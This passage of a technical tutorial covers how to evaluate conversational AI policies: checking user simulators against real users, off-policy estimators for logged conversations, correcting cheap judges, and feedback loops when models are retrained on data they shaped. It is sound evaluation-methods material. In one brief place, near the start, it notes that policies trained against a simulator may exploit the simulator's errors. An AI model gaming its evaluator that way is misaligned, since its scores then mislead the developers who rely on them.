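3. Repeat the comparison with an assistant that behaves differently, using real conversations with that assistant as the reference.
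4. Test several policies with the simulator and with a small group of real users, and check that both rank the policies in the same order. Include policies trained against the simulator, because they are the most likely to exploit its errors.

For the second step, comparing two random groups of real users shows how much the rates vary by chance. Meshi and colleagues did a version of the third step by collecting 4,146 shopping conversations with a good recommender and a deliberately unhelpful one. Simulators trained only on conversations with the good recommender still reacted realistically to the bad one, becoming more frustrated and accepting fewer recommendations. The prompted simulator adapted less well.

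Zhou and colleagues recommend running the live test on a smaller set of tasks than the simulation, covering each domain and including both easy and hard tasks. The test still needs enough comparisons to detect the expected difference. If one policy wins 58% of comparisons, as in Suh and colleagues' study, a test needs about 300 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If each person makes several comparisons, the test needs more in total because they aren't independent. Testing each policy with simulators it wasn't trained against is a cheaper early check, but it can't replace testing with people.

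A simulator that passes testing can become unreliable later, because training can lead the assistant into conversation histories that are absent from the simulator's data. Suh and colleagues suggest periodically retraining the simulator on new human conversations, or starting from real histories and simulating only a few turns. Short simulations give errors less time to build up, but they may also end before the benefit of a good clarifying question appears.

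## Estimating a new model's value from old conversations

A developer wants to estimate how well a new assistant will do before it talks to customers, using a log of conversations with the current assistant and ratings or outcomes for many of them. Estimating one policy's value from another policy's data is called *off-policy evaluation*. The target is $J(\pi)$, the average final reward when the new policy $\pi$ writes all of the assistant's replies.

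In the support example, asking a question solves 80% of problems and guessing solves 50%. Suppose the logging policy asks in 10% of conversations, so it solves $0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.5 = 53\%$ of problems. The new policy asks in 90%, so it will solve 77%. The developer doesn't know this yet and has only the log.

Averaging the logged outcomes gives 53%, which is the value of the old policy. The developer could instead have the new model reply to the stored histories and let a judge score those replies. That measures how well the new model continues conversations another model started. Only a tenth of the logged histories contain a customer's answer to a question, so the test would mostly measure how the new model follows up a guess, though it will seldom guess in its own conversations. The score would also come from the judge instead of customers, who never saw the new replies.

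### Reweighting the log

*Importance sampling* counts each logged conversation more or less heavily, depending on how much more or less often the new policy would have produced it. This importance weight is the ratio of the conversation's probabilities under the two policies. As in trajectory-level DPO, the users' responses cancel, which leaves

$$w(\tau) = \frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_{\log}(\tau)} = \prod_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\log}(y_h \mid s_h)}, \qquad\text{and}\qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_{\log}}\big[w(\tau)\,r(\tau)\big].$$

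The estimate is the average of $w(\tau)\,r(\tau)$ over the log. In the example, a conversation with a question has weight $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and one with a guess has weight $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$. A typical log of 1,000 conversations contains 100 questions, of which 80 led to a solution, and 900 guesses, of which 450 did. The estimate is

$$\frac{80 \times 9 + 450 \times \tfrac19}{1000} = \frac{720 + 50}{1000} = 0.77,$$

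which is the right answer, although nobody has run the new policy.

The method works without a model of how users behave, but only under four conditions. The logging policy must have some chance of giving any reply the new policy might give, which is the coverage condition again. The developer must know the probabilities with which the logging policy chose its replies. Users must respond to a given reply as they did when the log was collected. Finally, as *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) points out, the log must not have been used to train or choose the new policy. Training favours replies that did well in the log, some of them by luck, so evaluating on the same conversations would overestimate the new policy's value.

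### What a thousand conversations are worth

The estimate of 0.77 rests mainly on the 100 conversations with a question. The *effective sample size* puts a number on this:

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

In the example, the weights add up to $100 \times 9 + 900 \times \tfrac19 = 1000$, and their squares add up to $100 \times 81 + 900 \times \tfrac{1}{81} \approx 8111$. The effective sample size is therefore $1000^2 / 8111 \approx 123$. As a rule of thumb, the developer can learn about as much from the log as from 123 live conversations with the new policy.

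Suppose a conversation contains five independent turns of this kind. The average squared weight is 8.11 for one turn, so it is $8.11^5 \approx 35{,}100$ for all five. A thousand logs are then worth $1000 / 35{,}100 \approx 0.03$ of one live conversation. The table shows why.

| Questions asked in five turns | Expected number in 1,000 logs | Weight | Share of the new policy's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
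| 0 | 590 | 0.00002 | 0.001% |
| 1 | 328 | 0.001 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 73 | 0.11 | 0.8% |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 7.3% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 729 | 32.8% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 59,049 | 59.0% |

About 92% of the new policy's conversations will contain four or five questions, but most logs of this size contain no such conversations.

A developer who applies the formula to actual data can miss this failure. Suppose a log has eight three-question conversations and none with four or five. The weights add up to about 81 and their squares to about 649, so the formula gives an effective sample size of 10. The true figure is 0.03. The formula's result is too high because it leaves out the huge weights of conversations that never occurred. The average weight is a better warning sign, since it should be close to 1 and is 0.08 in this log.

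### Getting more from the same log

If users rate each turn separately, the estimate can ignore decisions that came after the rating. A reward at turn 2 can't depend on what the assistant did at turn 4, so it needs only the weights of the first two turns:

$$\hat J_{\mathrm{PD}} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big(\prod_{k=1}^{h} \rho_{i,k}\Big)\, r_{i,h}, \qquad \rho_{i,k} = \frac{\pi(y_{i,k} \mid s_{i,k})}{\pi_{\log}(y_{i,k} \mid s_{i,k})}.$$

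With the weights above, 1,000 logs are equivalent to 123 conversations for judging the first turn, 15 for the second and about 2 for the third. This *per-decision* estimator has no advantage when the only reward comes at the end. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes the estimator to Precup's work in 2000 and warns that even the self-normalised form often gives estimates that vary too much to be useful.

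Self-normalisation divides the weighted sum of rewards by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This keeps the estimate within the range of the observed rewards, whereas plain importance sampling can give an estimated solve rate of 130%. In the one-turn example, self-normalisation cuts the standard error from 0.077 to 0.036. It introduces a small bias that shrinks as the log grows. When one conversation has nearly all the weight, though, the estimate is nearly equal to that conversation's outcome.

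Clipping sets a maximum weight. With a maximum of 5, the plain estimate in the example falls to $(80 \times 5 + 450 \times \tfrac19)/1000 = 0.45$, which makes the new policy look worse than the old one. Self-normalising the clipped weights gives 0.75. Clipping also raises the effective sample size from 123 to 143, although the log contains no more information. A developer should therefore calculate the effective sample size before clipping.

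The *direct method* avoids weights by fitting a model $\hat Q(s,y)$ of the final result and averaging its predictions over the replies the new policy would give. It varies little from one log to another, but any systematic error in $\hat Q$ goes straight into the answer. Doubly robust estimation uses the same predictions and corrects them with the logged outcomes. For a single decision,

$$\hat J_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\hat V(s_i) + w_i\big(r_i - \hat Q(s_i, y_i)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat V(s) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid s)\,\hat Q(s,y).$$

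The estimator fails only when both $\hat Q$ and the weights are wrong. Suppose the weights are right but $\hat Q$ wrongly predicts that asking solves 60% of problems. The direct method gives $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.59$. In the log, outcomes for the 100 questions were on average 0.2 higher than predicted. With a weight of 9 on each question, the correction adds $100 \times 9 \times 0.2 / 1000 = 0.18$ and brings the estimate back to 0.77. If instead $\hat Q$ is right and the weights are wrong, the prediction errors average zero for each kind of reply, so the correction also averages zero.

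Jiang and Li extended this to several turns by applying the correction from the last turn backwards:

$$\hat J_h = \hat V(s_h) + \rho_h\big(r_h + \hat J_{h+1} - \hat Q(s_h, y_h)\big), \qquad \hat J_{H+1} = 0.$$

A good $\hat Q$ removes the noise from the old policy's choice of replies, but not the noise in how users respond or whether their problems get solved. The weights of earlier turns still multiply that remaining noise. Jiang and Li also derived a lower bound on the variance of such estimates, and their estimator reaches it in certain cases. The case they treat as hardest is the one where the state is the entire history, as it is in a conversation.

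### When ratings are missing for a reason

Every estimate so far assumes that each logged conversation has an outcome, but people rate only some of what they see. Recommender systems had this problem long before chatbots did. A film site gets ratings only for films that it showed or that users picked themselves, and people mostly pick films they expect to like.

Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, correct for this by dividing each observed error by its *propensity*, the probability that the rating would be observed. With $U$ users, $I$ films, prediction error $\delta_{u,i}$ and propensity $P_{u,i}$, the estimated average error is

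$$\hat R = \frac{1}{U I} \sum_{(u,i)\ \text{rated}} \frac{\delta_{u,i}}{P_{u,i}}.$$

A rating that had a 1% chance of appearing represents 100 similar ratings. The method requires every user–film pair to have some chance of being rated.

One test of the weighted estimates used a constructed table of complete ratings for 1,683 films. About 5% of the ratings were revealed, with high ratings much more likely to appear. One flawed predictor mistook a number of 1-star films for 5-star films, and another made the same number of mistakes on 4-star films. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026. The ordinary average over the revealed ratings gave 0.011 and 0.173, making the first predictor look better, because the 1-star films it got wrong hardly ever appeared. The weighted estimates matched the true values to three decimal places.

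The test used known propensities. When users choose what to rate, the propensities have to be estimated, and the log alone may not be enough. Suppose half of a support assistant's customers are satisfied, and 30% of the satisfied customers leave a rating but only 10% of the others do. Then 75% of the ratings are positive. Weights of $1/0.3$ and $1/0.1$ would recover the true 50%, but nobody can work out those rates from the ratings alone, because they don't show how many of the customers who left no rating were satisfied. Asking a random sample of customers whether they were satisfied would make it possible to estimate the rates. Schnabel and colleagues took a similar approach with song ratings from Yahoo. They estimated the propensities using a small sample of ratings for randomly chosen songs, then trained a recommender with the weights. Its mean squared error on random songs was 0.989,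 compared with 1.891 for the same kind of model without weights.

A conversation log can need both corrections, one for which replies the old policy chose and one for which users rated them. The two weights multiply, which further reduces the effective sample size.

### Win rates from logged preferences

A preference log contains comparisons and no rewards. Each entry has an opening message, two responses $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ that the logging policy wrote independently, and a label $Z$ that is 1 if the rater preferred $Y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The natural target is the probability that raters would prefer the new policy's response to the old one's. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, show that

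$$P(\pi \succ \pi_{\log}) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(Y_1)\,Z + w(Y_2)\,(1-Z)\big].$$

Weighting by $w(Y_1)$ makes the first response count as if the new policy had written it, while the second still comes from the old policy. The average of $w(Y_1)Z$ is therefore the new policy's win rate against the old one. The same is true with the responses swapped, so we can use every pair twice by averaging the two versions. Each comparison then contributes half the weight of its winning response.

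Suppose raters compare whole support conversations, as in the opening section, and prefer one with a question to one with a guess 65% of the time. Of 1,000 logged pairs, about 10 contain two questions, 180 contain one of each and 810 contain two guesses. The winner asked a question in $10 + 0.65 \times 180 = 127$ pairs and guessed in the other 873. The estimated win rate is

$$\frac{127 \times 4.5 + 873 \times \tfrac{1}{18}}{1000} \approx \frac{571.5 + 48.5}{1000} = 0.62.$$

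The identity doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model, so it holds even if preferences are cyclic (A over B, B over C, and C over A). It requires coverage, known probabilities, and raters who would judge the new pairs as they judged the old ones. If different models wrote the two responses, each response needs a weight based on the model that wrote it.

The result compares the new policy only with the logging policy. If policy A beats the logging policy 62% of the time and policy B beats it 58% of the time, raters could still prefer B to A, unless a single reward explains all their choices. We can compare A and B directly by averaging $w_A(Y_1)\,w_B(Y_2)\,Z$, but multiplying the two weights reduces the effective sample size again.

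A model $\hat g$ that predicts the rater's choice makes this estimator doubly robust too:

$$\hat p = \frac1n \sum \Big[\tfrac12 \sum_{a=1}^{2} \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\,\hat g(x, y, Y_a) + \tfrac12\big(w(Y_1) - w(Y_2)\big)\big(Z - \hat g(x, Y_1, Y_2)\big)\Big].$$

Xu and colleagues checked it on a model trained to write positive film reviews, whose true win rate against its starting model was 0.681. They spoiled the preference model, the logging probabilities or both, and repeated each test 500 times. When both were spoiled, the error hardly fell beyond 800 pairs. When only one was spoiled, the error became small as the data grew, and when neither was, it was close to zero at 1,500 pairs. These tests used single replies. The identities also hold for two whole conversations with the same opening message, but the weights then multiply over turns, as before.

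An earlier method, from *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (Bhargava, Jain and colleagues, 2024), uses rankings of several responses. It defines a policy's value as the probability that the response the policy puts first is also the rater's favourite. It assumes the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings. Under that model, the favourite depends on which responses the rater saw but not on their order, so the weights can ignore the order and vary less. If raters see every candidate, the weights all equal 1. However, the method needs a fixed list of candidate responses, which open conversation doesn't have.

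### Weighting decisions instead of words

Each turn in the support example had two possible actions, but a language model chooses among an enormous number of texts. Differences in wording alone can make the weights very uneven.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) measured the effective sample size for single replies to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B. When they changed only its system prompt, the effective sample size fell to 0.6% of the log. When they changed only the random seed, every weight should have been 1, but the effective sample size was 26%. They suspect mismatched tokens and inconsistent probabilities from the API.

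A developer can avoid these problems when both policies use the same frozen model to write the text and differ only in a decision about it. The probability of the text given the decision then cancels, just as the probability of the user's responses does. Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data*, study a system that chooses a prompt, passes it to a frozen model that writes a film description, and records whether the user clicks. The action is the choice of prompt. The weights become large again when there are many prompts, so the researchers calculate weights for groups of similar sentences. This introduces some bias, but it lets a click also provide evidence about other prompts that lead to similar text.

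*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) is a rare study that uses real multi-turn conversations. Seven students used a coach that could search the web, run code on their health data and send emails, and they rated 280 of 350 turns. The evaluated policies chose only whether to use a tool and whether to answer briefly or in detail. Nobody had recorded the old policy's probabilities, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them with classifiers, clipped the weights at 50, and corrected for the unrated turns.

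A policy that always used a tool had the highest combined score, 0.304, compared with 0.044 for one that never did. But their 95% intervals overlapped (0.001 to 0.524 and −0.045 to 0.198). The lead also depended on how the score weighted its parts for different users. On the unweighted score for tool success and engagement, the policy that never used a tool did better (0.328 versus 0.229), and its estimated satisfaction was also slightly higher.

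The results differed widely between groups. For users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using a tool lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations. A sample of seven people in four groups is too small to establish this effect, but the result is a reason to look at groups separately in a larger study.

Ozolcer and Bae estimate the effect of changing the decision at a single turn in an old conversation, and they expressly don't claim an unbiased estimate of long-term value. Their weights correct for the choice at that turn but leave the history before it as the old policy produced it. A coach that always used tools would soon produce histories full of tool results, and users might react differently to the next one. Multiplying the weights over whole conversations of 30 or more messages would correct for this in theory, but the effective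 sample size would be close to zero.

### Correcting a cheap judge

A developer who can run the new model can generate replies freely, but reliable ratings are scarce. A language-model judge can score every reply, and the developer can use a few reliable ratings to correct the judge's scores.

Landesberg and Narayan's method fits an increasing curve that predicts the expensive label from the judge's score and the reply's length. In their main test, GPT-5 supplied the expensive labels and GPT-4.1 nano, which is about sixteen times cheaper, was the judge. They compared five policies: the logging model, its clone, the version with a changed prompt, a larger model, and one told to be unhelpful. With labels on 5% of replies, the method ranked 99% of policy pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. It ranked 94% correctly on average across all the sample sizes and labelling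 rates they tried. Its 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals from the raw judge scores never contained it, because they did not account for the judge's bias.

The curve comes from the old model's replies, and the judge may make different mistakes on the new model's. The method therefore includes an audit that uses 50 to 200 labelled replies from each new policy to check whether the corrected scores are right on average. The unhelpful policy failed the audit because its corrected scores were 0.31 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. The right response is to recalibrate or to decline to state its value. The policy was still clearly the worst of the five, so a method can rank policies reliably even when it can't estimate their values accurately.

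Their attempts to use the old replies alone went badly. A smoothing procedure raised the effective sample size above 80% for every policy, but the resulting estimates ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, slightly worse than a coin. Landesberg and Narayan blame coverage. If the new policy puts a share $\alpha$ of its replies in some region and the log has only a share $\beta$ there, the standard error is at least

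$$\frac{\sigma\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the smallest noise in the labels within that region and $\chi^2$ measures how unevenly the log covers it. For the larger model, $\alpha$ was 90% and $\beta$ was 19%. On their own, those shares only double the standard error, since $0.9/\sqrt{0.19} \approx 2.1$, whereas the combined inflation was about 24-fold. Most of it therefore came from uneven coverage within the region. The model with the changed prompt had a higher share, 49%, and a worse inflation of about 60-fold, so checking the share alone can mislead.

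Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, try to get around the likelihoods altogether. They start with labelled replies from the old model, unlabelled replies from the new one, and a cheap judge $\hat g$ that scores both. Their estimate is the judge's average on the $N$ new replies plus a weighted average of its errors on the $n$ old ones:

$$\hat J = \frac1N \sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat g(\tilde z_j) + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\big(g_i - \hat g(z_i)\big).$$

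The weights come from *optimal transport*, which moves one distribution onto another while keeping the average distance moved as small as possible. An embedding model turns every reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the distance is measured between these lists. Apart from some smoothing that speeds up the calculation, each new reply gives its share of the weight to the most similar labelled reply, so a labelled reply that resembles many new ones gets a large weight. The calculation doesn't require the probability of a reply under either model.

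They tested this on win rates against a pool of other models, with small language models as judges. On Chatbot Arena data, the average error was 0.049 for GPT-4 and 0.010 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 0.086 and 0.065 for the best alternative methods. The advantage was less certain on RewardBench 2, where the error for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 0.103, with a standard deviation of 0.077 over ten repetitions, compared with 0.125 for doubly robust estimation.

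The method assumes that the judge makes similar mistakes on replies with similar meanings. This can fail because two replies that differ by a single "not" can have nearly the same embedding, and the judge may be right about one and wrong about the other. Xiang and colleagues tested only fixed inputs and outputs and left multi-turn conversations to future work. Such conversations would bring back the problem of getting histories for the new model, because someone has to play the user before there are any new conversations to embed.

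### Simulating the environment from logs

For agents, a model of the environment can supply those histories. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train one on logged runs in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*. The model represents each observation, such as a web page, as a list of numbers. To predict the next observation from the history and the agent's latest action, the model starts with random noise and gradually turns it into such a list. An adapter converts the list into a form the new agent can read, the agent picks an action, and the cycle repeats. Another network predicts the rewards, and their average over many simulated runs is the estimate.

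They tested it on four benchmarks: multi-step questions, a science game, household tasks and online shopping. To get policies of known quality, they made agents choose a random action 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time and ran each version in the real environment. They then compared the estimated ranking with the real one using rank correlation, where 1 means the estimated order is perfect and −1 means it is reversed.

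| Method | Average rank correlation over six set-ups | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| World model | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Self-normalised importance sampling | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fitted Q-values | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Direct method | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Doubly robust | −0.15 | −0.90 |
| Importance sampling | −0.61 | −0.90 |

The trajectory weights in these tests spanned 16 to 30 orders of magnitude, so it isn't surprising that importance sampling collapsed. The world model's lead is encouraging, but five of the six set-ups ranked only five versions of one agent, and the 95% interval in the weakest case ran from −0.91 to 1.00. It is also easy to tell an agent that acts at random from one that doesn't. The tests don't show whether the method can distinguish between two good agents. They also measure only how well it ranks agents, so a developer can't get a success rate from the result.

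The world model favours observations after which the new agent assigns high probability to its own later actions. This steering can bias the estimates, because a real shopping site's response to a click doesn't depend on what the agent will do afterwards. But it did improve the rankings. Without it, the correlation on the shopping task fell from 0.90 to 0.30. Like a simulated user, a world model needs to be validated against real interactions with more than one policy.

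Liu and colleagues suggest using the estimates to rank candidates offline, then doing a limited number of real runs on the highest-ranked candidates or on those that are hardest to tell apart. This is a sensible use of the method, given the evidence for it.

### When to trust the estimate

A developer can work through the checks in this order:

1. Set aside conversations that played no part in training or choosing the new policy. Decide whether the weights will cover exact wording or a few recorded decisions.
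2. Calculate the weights for the logging policy itself. They should all equal 1. If they don't, the recorded probabilities are wrong.
3. Calculate the weights for the new policy, without clipping. Look at their average, the effective sample size, and how much of the total belongs to the few largest.
4. Check overlap separately. List the sequences of decisions the new policy will make most often and count them in the log. For whole texts, Landesberg and Narayan use logged replies only if at least 70% fall in the region where the new model's typical replies lie. They set that threshold for differences of about 0.02 with some 5,000 prompts, so other tasks may need a different one.
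5. Compare a self-normalised estimate with a doubly robust one. Calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole users, since turns from the same person aren't independent, and report each important group separately.

The developer should refuse to give an estimate if a common behaviour of the new policy is missing from the log, if the average weight is far from 1, or if the two estimates disagree by more than their uncertainty allows. The developer should also refuse if the interval is wide enough to include both results that would justify a launch and results that would rule it out. In the one-turn example, 123 effective conversations give a 95% interval of about ±7 points, which is narrow enough to detect an improvement from 53% to 77% but too wide to detect a 5-point improvement. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would require about 2,200 logged conversations if each has one such turn,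 and about 9.6 million if each has five.

At that stage, a small randomised test needs far fewer conversations. Randomly assigning 5% of the next 1,000 users to the new policy gives the developer 50 real conversations with it, whereas 1,000 old logs with five such turns were equivalent to 0.03 of a conversation. Detecting the improvement from 53% to 77% with 80% probability takes about 58 conversations with each policy, and detecting a rise from 53% to 58% takes about 1,550. The results apply to users' behaviour during the test, which may change after deployment.

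The developer can also keep the current model and randomise one of its decisions. Suppose the old assistant tossed a coin at each of the five turns to decide whether to ask a question, and the system recorded the probabilities. The average squared weight per turn would fall from 8.11 to $0.9^2/0.5 + 0.1^2/0.5 = 1.64$, and over five turns it would be $1.64^5 \approx 11.9$. A thousand of these conversations would be about as informative as 84 live ones, and the developer could use the same log to evaluate any other policy that differs only in how often it asks.

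## Retraining on data that the deployed model has shaped

After launch, each round of use supplies training data for the next model. IterPO repeats this cycle deliberately, but most systems that retrain on user data go through it whether or not anyone planned it. Recommender systems were among the first to do so.

### How recommenders learn from their own effects

Suppose a music service has two songs, and one listener in ten likes each. By chance, it at first recommends one song to 900 people and the other to 100, so the songs get 90 and 10 likes. A system that counts likes will then favour the first song even more. Dividing likes by recommendations would show that listeners like the songs equally, but only if the service recorded both numbers and kept recommending both songs.

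In 2018, Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated this kind of loop and found that training on data shaped by earlier recommendations made people's choices more alike without making the recommendations more useful. A year later, Ray Jiang and colleagues at DeepMind analysed loops they called degenerate, in which recommendations and a person's interests reinforce each other so that the interests drift without limit.

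Later simulations have tested whether each person's choices also become narrower. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. Simulated customers took a recommended item with a fixed probability, the *adoption rate*, and otherwise chose for themselves. The recommender retrained periodically on the growing record of purchases. Individual customers bought a more varied mix of products, with most of the gain among medium and heavy buyers, while purchases overall became concentrated on fewer products.

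*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, reversed the finding about individuals. It added listening histories from Last.fm and looked at changes over time. At the end of a simulation, customers with a higher adoption rate could still look more varied than those with a lower one. But when the adoption rate stayed fixed, individual diversity fell over time with every recommender and in both datasets. Concentration on popular items often increased, as before, though this depended on the recommender and the market.

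Part of the decline may come from how the simulated customers choose. When they choose for themselves, 40% of their options are items popular with everyone and another 40% are items they often chose before. Both lists update as the simulation runs, so choices could narrow even without a recommender. The 2025 study measures diversity by how evenly people spread their purchases, so someone who buys two products equally often counts as more varied than someone who buys twenty unevenly.

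### Stable models and optimal models

The theory of performative prediction applies well beyond recommenders. A bank that predicts a high risk of default, for example, may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, describe such effects with a map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters $\theta$. Retraining fits each new model to the data its predecessor produced:

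$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model, and *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss after its own deployment:

$$\theta_{S} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{S})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big], \qquad \theta_{O} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

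Stability is defined by comparing models on the same fixed data, while optimality is defined by evaluating each model on the data it would itself produce.

A model can be stable and still perform poorly. In a hypothetical variation on the support example, customers adapt to the assistant over several months. Customers who are used to the assistant guessing write short messages and often leave when it asks a question, while those who are used to questions have the details ready. The table shows how many problems each approach solves.

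| | Assistant guesses | Assistant asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Customers used to guesses** | 60% | 50% |
| **Customers used to questions** | 55% | 80% |

When an assistant always guesses, its customers get used to guesses, and guessing then works best with them. Always guessing is therefore stable, since retraining on these conversations will never favor asking questions. Yet an assistant that always asked would solve 80% of problems once customers got used to it. A two-week trial of asking questions would not reveal this, because it would measure a success rate close to 50%.

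Retraining settles down when the model moves the data only weakly compared with how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. Let $\kappa$ be the furthest the data can move per unit of change in the parameters. Perdomo and colleagues measure this with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Let $L$ be the most that the gradient of the loss can change per unit of change in the data or the parameters, and let $m$ be the loss's minimum curvature. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

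$$\frac{\kappa L}{m} < 1,$$

and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most this ratio. With a ratio of 0.5, ten rounds leave less than a thousandth of the initial distance. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the model's influence is weak. The support example has two stable policies, so it falls outside the condition, which allows only one.

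Some loops have no stable model. Suppose a traffic app predicts congestion on a road as a number between 0 and 1. If the prediction is below 1/2, drivers choose the road and congestion is 1. Otherwise they avoid it and congestion is 0. Retraining on only the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If the app instead starts at 0 and then predicts the average of all outcomes so far, its next predictions are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2 and so on. They approach 1/2, which has the lowest loss possible here.

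In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) prove a general result of this kind for *no-regret* algorithms, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. If a developer deploys models picked at random from those the algorithm has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, however strongly the models affect the data. When that effect is strong, finding a single stable model can be computationally intractable even if one exists. The result does not guarantee quality, and in the support example, always guessing would still count as stable.

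### When a weak signal survives strong feedback

In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) asks what happens when a model's predictions account for most of the outcome. His main example is a video site that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives high predictions more prominence, so that they partly fulfil themselves. After the site deploys predictor $f_t$, the average watch time of video $x$ is

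$$a f^*(x) + b f_t(x).$$

Here $f^*$ is a *stable signal*, a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as the video's quality. The coefficient $a$ is the strength of that signal and $b$ the strength of the feedback. The site retrains by minimising squared error plus a penalty $\lambda f(x)^2$ on large predictions, which gives

$$f_{t+1} = \frac{a f^* + b f_t}{1+\lambda}, \qquad\text{with fixed point}\qquad \frac{a}{1+\lambda-b}\, f^*.$$

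Each round multiplies the remaining error by $b/(1+\lambda)$, so retraining converges if $b$ lies between $-(1+\lambda)$ and $1+\lambda$.

In an example with $a = 0.2$, $b = 0.9$ and no penalty, a good video has quality 1 and a poor one has quality 0. The site initially predicts 0 for the good video and 2 for the poor one, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

| Rounds of retraining | Prediction for the good video | Prediction for the poor video |
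|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 7 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Limit | 2 | 0 |

After ten rounds, $0.9^{10} \approx 35\%$ of the initial error remains, but the good video has been ahead since the seventh. The limit is twice the true quality, so retraining recovers the ranking but not the scale.

With $b = 1.2$, the error grows by a fifth every round, and the poor video stays ahead while both predictions increase without limit. A penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ reduces the growth factor to $1.2/1.5 = 0.8$. The predictions then settle at 0.67 and 0, and the good video overtakes the poor one in the seventh round. If only the ranking matters, the site can instead rescale all its predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that the rescaled predictions line up with the stable signal however strong the positive feedback is, unless they start exactly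 opposite to it.

The penalty in RLHF works differently, because it pulls the policy towards a reference model and not towards zero. If the video site penalised departures from its initial predictions $f_0$, the same algebra would give a limit of

$$\frac{a f^* + \lambda f_0}{1+\lambda-b}.$$

With $b = 1.2$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the good video would settle at 0.67 and the poor one at 3.33. Retraining would converge, but it would never correct the original mistake.

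The site can calculate $b$ from two successive updates. Without a penalty, the good video's prediction goes from 0 to 0.2 to 0.38. The changes are 0.2 and 0.18, so $b$ is $0.18/0.2 = 0.9$. With a penalty, the site must multiply this ratio by $1+\lambda$ to get $b$. It can then subtract the feedback from an update to find how much of the prediction comes from quality.

This calculation fails if anything else changes between rounds. Suppose the video becomes topical and its signal rises from 0.2 to 0.25 in the second round. The prediction rises by 0.23 instead of 0.18, so the ratio is 1.15, which suggests runaway feedback even though $b$ is still 0.9. Random noise can cause the same error once the predictions have nearly settled, because the real changes are then tiny.

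The ranking can also be wrong if some items benefit more from feedback than others. Without a penalty, a video with a signal of 0.2 and feedback of 0.5 settles at $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. A worse video with a signal of 0.15 and feedback of 0.9 settles at $0.15/0.1 = 1.5$. A sensational video that gains a lot from prominence can therefore permanently outrank a better one.

Hardt assumes that deployment can change how often people see each video, but that every video keeps some audience. A site that shows only its ten top-ranked videos will never collect the data to correct a mistake about the eleventh. This may be one reason why simulated recommenders narrow people's choices, while retraining in Hardt's model recovers from a bad start.

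### Policies that change their environment

In an ordinary sequential decision problem, a reply affects what the user says next, but the rule $T$ for how users respond stays the same. In *performative reinforcement learning*, $T$ and the rewards can change with the policy. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy stable if it is the best one for the environment it has produced, and optimal if it earns the most reward once the environment has responded to it.

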